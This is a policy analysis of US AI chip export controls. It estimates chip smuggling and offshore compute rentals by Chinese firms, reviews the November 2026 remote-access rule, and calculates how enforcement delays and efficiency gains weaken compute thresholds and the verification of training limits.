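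Epoch's simulation cannot show whether smuggling increased during the H20 ban, because the model assumes that it did. Epoch raised the upper limit on a seller's annual volume from 12,000 chips to 40,000 for those months. Events in 2026 are a slightly better test. The US relaxed its policy on H200s that January, yet the average price of servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia rose sharply, according to Nanos and colleagues. This suggests that demand for the newest chips mattered more than the H20 ban. However, Beijing kept most of the licensed H200s out, so Chinese buyers still had good reason to turn to smugglers.

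Weak enforcement explains the scale of smuggling better than it explains its growth. CNAS found that the BIS enforcement budget had shrunk in real terms even as the bureau took on more work after 2022. Interceptions abroad were also small. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a consignment falsely declared as electrical components. Its value equaled less than three days of the gap that Juniewicz found in the Malaysian trade data.

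There is little sign that enforcement was weaker in 2025 than in 2024, and Malaysia's permit rule strengthened it somewhat from July. But slow investigations left existing smuggling channels open just as better chips became available. Megaspeed's later imports are an example, though how much they added to the smuggled total depends on how many of the chips left its data centres.

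## How much restricted compute is used through foreign data centres?

Chinese companies may rent at least as much AI computing power outside China as smugglers have brought into the country. These rentals were generally lawful until November 2026. There is little evidence of how much they rent. By one estimate, they rent a minimum of about 670,000 H100-equivalents, but the contracts that journalists have identified account for less than a fifth of that. The United States restricted these rentals 37 months after its officials first raised the problem publicly, although they probably had the power to act much sooner.

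### Why renting was lawful

Export controls apply to goods, software and technical information that move to another country or another owner. When a company in Shanghai rents servers in Indonesia, it sends data and instructions over the internet and receives results, but the chips stay in Indonesia. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley's guide to the new rule, traces the legal position to January 2009, when BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export regulations. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. It also allowed American companies to let foreigners use a program on their servers, provided the foreigners could not download it or obtain its code.

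The chip controls of October 2022 did not change this. A Chinese company needed a licence to import an H100 but could still rent thousands of them in foreign data centres.

Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, distinguishes compute rented in third countries from compute rented inside the United States. BIS could restrict rentals in third countries by attaching conditions to chip exports, but for years it generally chose not to. It has much less power over rentals inside the United States, because a sale to a company operating there is not an export, even if the company's parent is Chinese. Tan thinks Chinese companies mostly rent in third countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States.

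### From warning to rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged the problem in its October 2023 chip rule by asking for public comments on cloud access to restricted chips.

| Date | Step | Months since October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | BIS asks for comments on cloud access | 0 |
| January 2024 | Commerce proposes that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers | 3 |
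| September 2024 | House passes the first Remote Access Security Act, which stalls in the Senate | 11 |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with limited controls on cloud access | 15 |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | 19 |
| January 2026 | House passes a revised Remote Access Security Act | 27 |
| November 2026 | BIS rule on remote access takes effect | 37 |
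| February 2027 | Deadline for existing rentals to obtain a licence | 40 |

The lag was therefore a little over three years, or just over four if officials should have seen the problem when they wrote the first chip controls.

The customer-identification proposal would have done little to stop rentals. It would mainly have shown the government who was renting from American cloud providers and foreign resellers of their services. It would not have covered an Indonesian company renting out its own chips. More than two years after the proposal, King was not aware of any provider giving the government figures on Chinese use (*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, May 2026).

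The Remote Access Security Act would go further by redefining exports to include remote access, which would also let BIS restrict rentals inside the United States. The House passed the revised bill 369 to 22, according to Gear Live, but the Senate had not voted on it by the summer.

BIS eventually restricted foreign data centres without the bill, so Congress's slowness does not explain the delay. It used an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Commerce relied on a 2018 export control law to skip the usual consultation. The rule came into force three days after its release. The law was already five years old when BIS asked for comments in 2023.

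Tan suggests that officials held back because they did not yet consider remote access an imminent threat and saw advantages in leaving it open. If so, some of the 37 months was a policy choice, not enforcement lag. The last 18 months are harder to defend on those grounds, because BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule's limited cloud controls in May 2025 and promised a replacement, but had none until November 2026.

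### Chips for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries

A Chinese company can also use chips abroad by having a foreign subsidiary buy them. The United States closed this route in October 2023 by extending its chip controls to Chinese companies' foreign units, but its later decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule put that restriction in doubt.

On 31 May 2026, Commerce issued guidance that it would enforce the licence requirement for any company headquartered in China, including its subsidiaries abroad. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* dates the start of the gap to the announcement of May 2025, about a year earlier. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) gives 18 months, but the gap would then have started before BIS issued the Diffusion Rule. It also reports that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had been a gap.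 If there was none, any unlicensed sales to these subsidiaries were illegal and the problem was enforcement. Otherwise, the sales were lawful and the delay was in clarifying the rule.

Nobody has published a count of the chips that subsidiaries bought in that year. According to NTD, the guidance did not require data centres to stop using the chips, and it did not cut off servicing. BTW Media's *Commerce closes AI chip overseas subsidiary loophole* reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim criticised the delay and called for the Commerce secretary to testify.

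The guidance also did not restrict rentals. For almost six more months, a subsidiary in Malaysia that could no longer buy Blackwell chips could still rent them from a Malaysian company.

### How much Chinese companies rent

Reports of Chinese rentals often mix chips a customer has ordered with chips that are installed and running. The table lists the two separately, with each B200 counted as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

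| Customer and location | Type of evidence | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | Reported use | About 2,300 Blackwells | About 5,200 |
| Alibaba and ByteDance, Singapore and Malaysia | Reported use | Not known | Not known |
| Tencent, Japan | Contract worth $1.2 billion | 15,000 B200s | About 34,000 |
| ByteDance, Malaysia | Plan worth $2.5 billion | 36,000 B200s | About 82,000 |

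Tan cites a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using the Indonesian chips to train AI systems for finance and science. Tencent made its agreement with a Japanese cloud provider in December 2025. TechSpot cites people who told the Financial Times that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest large language models in Southeast Asia. These people described a steady move to foreign data centres since April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20.

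The ByteDance plan shows that a contract can greatly overstate the compute in use. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) describes the project, to be carried out by the data centre operator Aolani. But w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* quotes an Aolani spokesperson as saying that the company was operating only about $100 million worth of hardware. At the project's average price of $69,000 per chip, that would be about 1,400 B200s, or 4 per cent of the plan. Aolani intended to get the rest from Aivres, which may also have supplied Megaspeed.

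The quantities in the table add up to about 121,000 H100-equivalents, most of them planned or under contract. The true total must be higher, because the table has no number for Alibaba and includes only one of ByteDance's arrangements. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's computing power for five to seven years. Chinese cloud and data centre companies are also expanding in these three countries, according to Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026).

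King estimated the total from the number of chips sold. The main American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022. After allowing for what American AI developers rent, she put Chinese use at between 670,000 and 9 million. The upper figure is the most Chinese customers could be renting, and would be almost half of the world's AI computing power.

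Other estimates point to the lower part of King's range. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.7 million H100-equivalents for China's total, including rentals, was based on supply. A second analyst used demand to estimate 2.8 million, and the two compared results only after both had finished. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China held about 1.9 million at the end of 2025, and *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* confirms that Epoch AI's totals for China exclude computing power rented offshore. Subtracting Epoch AI's figure from the other two leaves 800,000 to 900,000 for rentals. This is a rough figure, because the estimates have different dates and wide margins of error, and China's own stock grew in 2026.

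If the estimate for rentals is about right, they provide more computing power than Epoch's median estimate for smuggling, which was 660,000. But not all of these rentals undermine the export controls. ByteDance earns a quarter of its revenue outside China, according to w.media, and would need some foreign data centres to serve its users there under any rules.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts remote access by controlling chip supplies. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go to a data centre, in any foreign country, that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under an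 American arms embargo, such as China. BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so the rule is not an outright ban.

The limit is an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. Morrison Foerster explains that it applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The rule also covers changes of use. If an operator in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, the operator needs a licence at that point, even if it bought them second-hand.

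Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, are exempt.

BIS now also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports, which Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes as monthly. They are not exempt from the remote-access control, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence for chips it intends to rent to Alibaba above the limit. Japan is not one of the five countries, so only the remote-access control applies to Tencent's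 Japanese contract.

BIS also warned that it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, with measures ranging from import restrictions to a lower status in the American export control system. This gives Malaysia and Thailand a reason to police data centres on their territory, although neither has agreed to the rule.

Chinese companies can still use data centres inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that they can legally build their own there and use them from abroad. If BIS enforces the new rule strictly, some demand could move from Southeast Asia to the United States unless Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act.

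#### The dispute over past rentals

BIS also made assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that served Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable". Wiley's lawyers read the 2009 and 2014 opinions to mean that export controls did not bar such rentals before November 2026.

If BIS can treat some earlier projects as violations, it could penalise operators for chips they installed years ago in reliance on its own published advice, which a court might well find unfair. The legal question also affects how to classify the rentals of the past four years, which resulted from a coverage gap if they were lawful and from weak enforcement if they were not.

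### What a company can train below the limit

At about 15,800 TPP each, roughly 760 H100s reach the limit, as do 333 of the newer B200s. Dividing the limit by the bit length gives the computing speed it allows, which for 16-bit arithmetic is

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion FLOP per second, or 7.5 × 10^17.

If the chips average 40 per cent of full speed, they perform 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. Dividing the size of a training run by that speed gives its duration. The last column assumes that a customer rents up to the limit at ten separate sites and can combine them without losing speed.

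| Training run | FLOP | Time at the limit | Time with ten such sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp | 3.8 × 10^24 | 5 months | 15 days |
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 13 months | 39 days |
| California, New York and South Korea threshold | 10^26 | 10.6 years | 13 months |
| Largest run of August 2026, on trend | 3.7 × 10^27 | 390 years | 39 years |

The limit therefore rules out frontier training but still allows useful models. A Chinese developer could train a model the size of V3.2-Exp in five months without a licence. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which some developers already use for much of the work, could cut all these times by up to half. Better algorithms will also weaken the limit over time. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, a capability that now takes 13 months of training at the limit could then take a little over four.

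Most of the known rentals far exceed the permitted total processing performance (TPP). INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips have about seven times the permitted amount. Tan describes them as enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. That is right for today's frontier models, but a training run using the chips at 40 per cent of full speed could still pass the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold in eight weeks.

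A large customer can also do a lot of computation in the 90-day period. If all 15,000 of Tencent's B200s were already running, they could perform about 10^26 FLOP before the February deadline. A company that began a large training run in November could finish it before needing a licence.

#### Splitting the work between sites

Whether ten sites would count as one depends on how they are connected. To train a single model across them, the developer must keep exchanging updates between the sites, which looks like sharing resources as a unified whole. If the sites counted as one, their combined TPP would be ten times the limit. A customer could argue that the sites are not linked if they belong to different operators and only the customer's own software connects them. Morrison Foerster expects how to add up sites to be a main subject of the public comments, due by 19 January 2027.

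Much of a developer's work does not need the sites to be connected. The developer can test a different idea at each one, train ten smaller models, or answer users' questions from the nearest site. For these purposes, ten unconnected sites at the limit provide about 7,600 H100-equivalents without a licence.

A customer willing to break the rule could also hide its connection to China. Tan notes that a company can spread a training run over several clusters, rent through shell companies and disguise its location. Each operator would then see a small customer with no obvious link to China. BIS requires suppliers and data centres to investigate who owns their customers, but no operator can see what the same customer rents elsewhere.

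### The case for allowing rentals

A government that permits rentals keeps some control over the chips. The company that owns a rented H100 in Malaysia can disconnect a tenant in minutes, and it has reason to comply with Washington because it wants more Nvidia chips, replacement parts and American customers. Washington has no way to shut off an H100 that has been smuggled into Shenzhen. Tan adds that being able to threaten a cut-off gives the United States bargaining power, but that it can use the threat only once. Cutting off access early would also give Beijing another reason to replace American chips with its own.

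Rentals could also reveal what Chinese developers are training, because American law allows intelligence agencies to collect data on foreigners from American cloud providers. But cloud companies generally say they do not monitor their customers' work, so a government would have to demand more from them than it does now. It would also learn less from a Malaysian operator than from an American one.

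A cut-off comes too late for any model the customer has already trained, because a finished model is a file that a company can copy to China in hours. The Online Citizen and w.media both describe Chinese companies training models in Southeast Asia on Nvidia chips and then running them at home on Chinese ones. Losing access in 2027 would stop such a company from training its next model, but it would keep every earlier one. Control over rented chips is more valuable when the customer needs them every day, for example to serve millions of users.

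Restrictions also have drawbacks. Tan cites findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that BIS already struggles to enforce its hardware controls. Cloud companies would have to do most of the checking. Some foreign data centres might prefer Chinese chips that come without such requirements, though China currently has few to export. China could also retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting rare earth exports after the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

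BIS could keep some of the advantages of renting through its new licences, for instance by approving a rental on condition that the operator reports large training runs. Its January 2026 rule on H200s, published in the Federal Register, already sets similar conditions, requiring buyers to screen their own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

The first weeks of the rule support the claim that rentals are easier to stop than smuggling. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia asked the companies that build its servers to stop deliveries to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and that banks suspended lending for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives the research firm's count of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Most of that business is future projects, and data centres that already had Chinese customers could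 keep serving them until February.

Some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Those sales need watching, because a chip in a known data centre is much easier to find than one that has passed through a few resellers.

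## How much effect do compute thresholds lose during the delays?

No published study appears to measure how much effect compute thresholds lose while governments prepare to enforce them. The nearest work, *Agreements Have a Clock* (cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, 2026), is about compute growth and the verification of AI restraint. The estimates below are original calculations from published figures and are no more certain than those figures.

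The loss has to be measured in three separate ways, because a late AI law and a late chip rule do different kinds of damage. For AI laws, the measure is the number of models released before anyone could enforce the duties. For any fixed threshold, it is how far the technology has moved past that threshold. For chip rules, it is how much computing power companies sold before the rule applied. There is no sensible way to combine these into a single score, because that would require deciding how many smuggled chips are as bad as one unexamined model.

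### Models released before enforcement

Developers had released roughly 64 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained its enforcement powers. This figure is an interpolation between Kumar and Manning's median forecasts of 45 models by the end of 2025 and 77 by the end of 2026. Their 90 per cent intervals give a range of 43 to 96. The actual number was probably in the lower half of that range, because Epoch AI's count rose from 24 at the end of 2024 to 33 in mid-2025 and at that pace would have reached about 53 by August 2026.

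The table applies Kumar and Manning's medians to the other laws. The last two columns show the number of models released before enforcement as a share of the total forecast for a later date.

| Law and threshold | Fines possible from | Models above the threshold by then | Share of all by end of 2026 | Share of all by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^25 FLOP | August 2026 | 64 | 83% | 39% |
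| California, 10^26 FLOP | January 2026 | 7 | 29% | 9% |
| New York and South Korea, 10^26 FLOP | January 2027 at the earliest for South Korea | 24 | 100% | 30% |

California's low share is partly due to its higher threshold. If the EU had also started enforcing in January 2026, 45 models, or 58 per cent of the end-of-2026 total, would still have come out before then.

Most of the European figure comes from the waiting periods in the AI Act. Only four models were above the threshold at the end of 2023, just after the negotiators agreed on it. If the Commission could have enforced the duties as soon as the Act entered into force in August 2024, about 15 models would have come out before enforcement began. The other 49 came out during the two years that legislators allowed for preparation.

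The loss is temporary for some of the 64 models. About 28 came out during the final year, when developers already had duties but the Commission could not fine them. The Commission can now act on any of those still on sale. The other 36 or so came out before the duties began and are exempt until August 2027.

These worldwide counts overstate the number of models that the EU could have regulated. Some were never on sale there, and Epoch's list of 33 also includes three video generators, which may not qualify as general-purpose models, and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. But Kumar and Manning note that companies that modify someone else's model may also have duties, and neither count includes those companies. Developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are building a model above the threshold, so the Commission's list should be more accurate than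 any outside estimate.

A simple count also treats all the models as equally important. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 40 times as much compute for Grok-3 as the French company Mistral used for Mistral Large, but each counts as one model.

### Threshold drift over one, two and three years

Suppose a government sets a threshold equal to the largest current training run, then takes one, two or three years to enforce it. Dividing 1 by the threshold drift, g^(L/12), gives the threshold's size relative to the largest run when enforcement begins. When g is the growth in algorithmic efficiency, the same calculation gives the share of the original compute that a developer then needs to match the original model.

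| Delay | Threshold as a share of the largest run, at 4× growth | At 5× | At 6× | Compute needed to match the original model, at 3× efficiency | At 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 25% | 20% | 17% | 33% | 10% |
| 24 months | 6.3% | 4.0% | 2.8% | 11% | 1.0% |
| 36 months | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 3.7% | 0.1% |

At the central growth rate of 5× a year, after two years the threshold covers models that use as little as 1/25 of the compute of the largest. By then, a developer can also match the model the government had in mind when it set the threshold with between a ninth and a hundredth of that model's compute, staying far below the threshold.

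The EU's threshold started at a fifth of the largest known run. On the trend, it stayed within a factor of ten of the largest run for only about five months after the agreement, and the Act had not entered into force by then. To be within a factor of ten when enforcement began, the threshold would have needed to be about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or seven times the largest run known in December 2023. Legislators would have found it hard to justify a threshold that no existing model had reached.

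The largest runs may have grown more slowly than the trend. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models, but OpenAI used less than it had for the previous model. If no developer had exceeded Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP by August 2026, the compute used in the largest run would have grown 9-fold since the agreement instead of 73-fold. The EU's threshold would still have been only about 2 per cent of that run's compute.

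Efficiency gains are harder to slow than the growth of training runs because much of the research behind them needs little hardware. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used in the papers that introduced 36 pre-training techniques found in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the techniques could have been developed with no more than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for this research. Faster enforcement of those controls would therefore do little to stop efficiency gains from weakening compute thresholds.

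The estimate leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, which can use far more compute than the original paper. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) adds that many ideas work in small experiments but not in large ones, so researchers at the frontier need big clusters to find the ones that work at scale. Barnett found that the computing capacity used for new techniques roughly doubled each year. If that trend continued, the median would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028.

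### Computing power sold before a rule applies

A chip rule that arrives late usually can't recover hardware that buyers already have. If sales of computing power double every D months, and have done so for a long time, the total ever sold also doubles every D months. The total L months ago was therefore 2^(−L/D) of today's, and the share sold since then is

1 − 2^(−L/D)

Epoch AI puts the current doubling time (D) at nine months. At that rate, a threshold loses 1 − 2^(−12/9), or about 60 per cent, of its effect during a 12-month delay. The table also shows the loss for a shorter and a longer doubling time.

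| Delay | Sales double every 6 months | Every 9 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| 24 months | 94% | 84% | 75% |
| 36 months | 98% | 94% | 88% |

These percentages are the share of the world's computing power sold while the rule was not in place. Most of it went to buyers whom no government wanted to stop. Epoch's median estimate puts the smuggled share at about 3 per cent of all computing power. If that share reaches restricted buyers, a 24-month delay lets through 3 per cent of the 84 per cent, or 2.5 per cent of everything sold.

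Counting from the day officials recognise a problem, a 24-month delay exposes 3.5 times as much computing power as a 12-month delay, and a 36-month delay exposes almost ten times as much. The share sold during the delay understates this growth because it can't exceed 100 per cent, so it makes the third year look less harmful than the first.

#### What fades and what remains

Once a rule is in force and works, it covers new chips, and the uncovered ones become a smaller part of the total. After a 24-month delay, the uncovered share falls from 84 per cent to 33 per cent within a year, 13 per cent within two years and 5 per cent within three. If smuggling had ended at the end of 2025, smuggled chips' share of the world's compute would fall from 3 per cent to 1.2 per cent by the end of 2026 and about 0.5 per cent a year later.

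However, the chips would still exist and could train the same models until they wore out. The falling share helps if Washington mainly wants American companies to have far more computing power than Chinese ones. But if a government wants to keep everyone from training a particular kind of model, these chips remain a problem no matter how many others the world builds.

Late rules can sometimes apply to chips already on the market. The United States took 37 months to restrict remote access, and by the formula, about 94 per cent of the world's AI computing power came onto the market in that time. But data centres can still cut off access to rented chips, unlike smuggled ones, so the government can recover much of the control it lost over this hardware.

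### What a small part of the smuggled stock could train

Five per cent of Epoch's median estimate of smuggled compute is about 33,000 H100-equivalents. If one developer ran all of them in a single cluster at 40 per cent of full speed, the cluster would perform about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP per second and pass the 10^26 FLOP threshold in 89 days. A training run as large as the largest in August 2026, as estimated from the trend, would take the same cluster about nine years.

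This conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that 33,000 H100-equivalents are in one place, which the known cases give only limited support. Epoch AI lists 12 alleged diversion cases, and only Supermicro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (about 111,000) involve enough hardware for such a cluster. The other ten total about 28,000, which would be too few even if one buyer obtained them all. The Supermicro indictment also describes a network of brokers between the intermediary and the final customers, which makes a single buyer less likely.

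Ordinary orders on the Chinese resale market are much smaller. One seller told the New York Times that companies bought 200 or 300 chips at a time. Epoch's list also includes an order of 2,400 chips for an electrical appliance company, large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff. The table shows how long clusters of these sizes would take at 40 per cent of full speed.

| Size of cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
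|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.7 years | 27 years |
| 2,400 | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 10 months |
| 33,000 | 9 days | 3 months |

If the stock is scattered in groups of a few hundred chips, almost none of it can train a model above either threshold in a useful time. The chips are still useful for research and for running finished models. Both uses add to China's AI capacity without triggering any training compute threshold. But a large company could combine smuggled chips with those it bought legally. A developer with 20,000 legal H100-equivalents would need only 13,000 smuggled ones to reach the cluster size in the last row.

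### What faster enforcement would have prevented

If the United States and its partners had stopped all smuggling into China at the end of 2024, about three-quarters of the computing power smuggled in during 2024 and 2025 would never have arrived. Epoch's median estimates are 159,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025.

The share of computing power that enforcement would have kept out falls quickly the later it starts. Epoch divides its 2024 estimate by quarter according to H100 production, which puts about 60 per cent in the second half of the year. On that basis, stopping the flow in mid-2024 would have prevented 90 per cent of the total, while stopping it in mid-2025 would have prevented about 38 per cent, if shipments were spread evenly over 2025. Partial enforcement can do as well as complete enforcement that starts later. Blocking half of all shipments from January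 2025 would have kept out as much computing power as blocking every shipment from July.

Three-quarters is an upper bound because buyers would have looked for substitutes. A company that could not get smuggled chips in 2025 could have rented more computing power in Malaysia or bought Huawei's chips. For most of the first four months of that year, it could also still have bought H20s. If buyers had replaced half of the missing chips, the net reduction would have been about 38 per cent.

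The calculation also assumes that officials could have stopped schemes that nobody has yet discovered, but faster investigations help only with known cases. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases together account for about 129,000 H100-equivalents at the midpoints of Epoch's ranges, after its deduction for inaccurate reports. Stopping both schemes before they diverted any chips would have prevented about 21 per cent of all smuggling if investigators have detected a quarter of it, 8 per cent if they have detected a tenth, and about two-thirds if they have detected 80 per cent. The rest of the loss comes from weak detection, which quicker prosecutions would not fix unless they deterred other smugglers.

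Even 21 per cent is a high estimate, because officials need time to recognise a scheme and gather evidence. In the Supermicro case, Epoch notes that BIS put a hold on shipments to the alleged intermediary long before prosecutors announced charges. Using the indictment date may therefore overstate how much hardware a faster prosecution would have kept out.

Smuggling is also only one way Chinese companies obtained American computing power. They bought about 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20s while those chips were legal to sell to them, and they appear to rent another 800,000 to 900,000 abroad. With the smuggled chips, the total is roughly 1.7 million, although the estimates have different dates. Better policing in 2025 could have affected at most the 480,000 smuggled that year, or 28 per cent of the total. Officials could have restricted the rentals and H20 purchases only by writing different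 rules or by writing the same rules sooner.

There is no similar calculation for AI laws. If the Commission had gained its powers in August 2025, it could have examined about 28 more models in their first months on sale, but nobody knows how many of those examinations would have found a serious risk. The office would also have had fewer staff to carry them out.

### Which assumptions matter most

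The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time while keeping the others at their central values. The last column shows the highest result divided by the lowest.

| Estimate | Assumption varied | Range tested | Result | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power sold in a 24-month delay | Doubling time of sales | 12 to 6 months | 75% to 94% | 1.3 |
| Time for smuggled cluster to reach 10^26 FLOP | Share of full speed | 40% to 20% | 3 to 6 months | 2 |
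| Models released before EU enforcement | Number of large models trained | Kumar and Manning's 90% interval | 43 to 96 | 2.2 |
| Growth of the largest run in 24 months | Yearly growth | 4× to 6× | 16-fold to 36-fold | 2.3 |
| Total smuggled compute | Share of smuggling detected | 80% to 10% | 190,000 to 1.5 million | 8 |
| Computing power sold during the delay | Length of delay | 12 to 36 months | 1 to 9.9 times the 12-month amount | 9.9 |
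| Fall in compute needed for a given capability in 24 months | Yearly efficiency gain | 3× to 10× | 9-fold to 100-fold | 11 |
| Time for smuggled cluster to reach 10^26 FLOP | Size of largest cluster | 33,000 to 2,400 | 3 months to 3.3 years | 14 |

Concentration matters most, followed by algorithmic efficiency. If the largest cluster had only 300 chips, the ratio would be 110 and concentration would matter even more. The ranges for the growth rates of chips and training runs are based on years of data, but the range for the detection rate is largely guesswork, and nobody outside China has a reliable list of where the smuggled chips are.

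The length of the delay has a larger effect than most of the technical assumptions, and it is the only entry in the table that governments choose directly. The doubling time of sales barely changes the share sold during a delay, so the 84 per cent figure for two years is fairly reliable. But that figure is the least informative about harm, because it includes everyone's chips.

Errors in the assumed detection rate and the assumed size of the largest cluster can add up. If investigators have detected only a tenth of smuggled chips and the largest cluster holds 5 per cent of the total, it has about 75,000 H100-equivalents and could reach 10^26 FLOP in 39 days. If they have detected 80 per cent and the largest cluster holds 1 per cent, it has about 1,900 and would need more than four years. The available evidence does not rule out either case, though the cluster of 75,000 would require a buyer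 able to gather chips from many sellers or a smuggling scheme as large as the biggest one alleged.

### When untracked hardware makes restraint impractical

The threshold laws now in force require developers to report and manage risks. A government might later want to stop some training runs altogether, which would make untracked chips a more serious problem. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose that option. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence.

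Barnett considers an arrangement that would ban training above a set amount of compute. Governments would gather all sizeable groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and let other countries verify this. Smuggling threatens the arrangement because smuggled chips may have no formal sales records for inspectors to follow. Barnett stresses that the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters, because even if governments can see the great majority of the world's chips, the rest could be enough for a large unmonitored training run. He thinks losing track of existing hardware would be difficult to reverse, but that governments could track new production fairly easily while so few factories make advanced chips.

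Barnett gives no number for how much untracked hardware is too much, and says there may be no visible point of no return. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) come closer to a number in *How to Catch a GPU*, where they ask how small a data centre must be for inspectors to be unable to find it.

By one estimate, satellite images can reveal a data centre once it holds about 10,000 H100-equivalents, if the owner makes no effort to hide it. A site of that size draws around 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres, and it stands out because buildings that small rarely have cooling towers. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or hotel. At 100, the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container. Small clusters are also hard to identify from electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much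 power.

The figure of 10,000 depends heavily on one test of a program that identifies data centres from satellite images. The program found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Four misses are too few to establish a firm limit, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But deliberate concealment could make sites harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not completely rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be hard to conceal. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace all but around a million of the rest.

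Whether a hidden site defeats a ban depends on how much training compute the ban allows. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several proposed agreements, whose limits on a single training run range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At 40 per cent of full speed, hidden clusters would reach those limits in the following times.

| Limit on training | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
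| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 80 years | 8 years | 10 months |

A limit of 10^27 FLOP is therefore fairly safe against a cluster of 10,000 chips, the largest that satellites might miss even if no one tries to hide it. But a cluster of 1,000 could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP in a month. Stricter agreements are harder to verify, and each smuggled chip weakens them more.

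Efficiency gains gradually remove the protection of a high limit. Training a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today would occupy the 10,000-chip cluster for eight years. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a developer who waited 23 months could train an equally capable model on the same cluster in one year. At a tenfold yearly gain, the wait would be 11 months. A stock of hidden chips that seems too small to matter can therefore become sufficient without growing. Restrictions on research might slow these gains, but Scher says he knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of about eight H100s, which is enough for many experiments.

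The Chinese government could probably find many of the chips smuggled into China, because selling them is legal there and some are in the hands of state institutions. The US government does not know where most of them are. If the Chinese government wanted such an agreement, it could declare the smuggled chips along with its other chips. American officials would then have to decide whether the declaration was complete, which would be harder because estimates of smuggling are so uncertain. The gap between Epoch's lower and upper figures for smuggled compute is enough for 130 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

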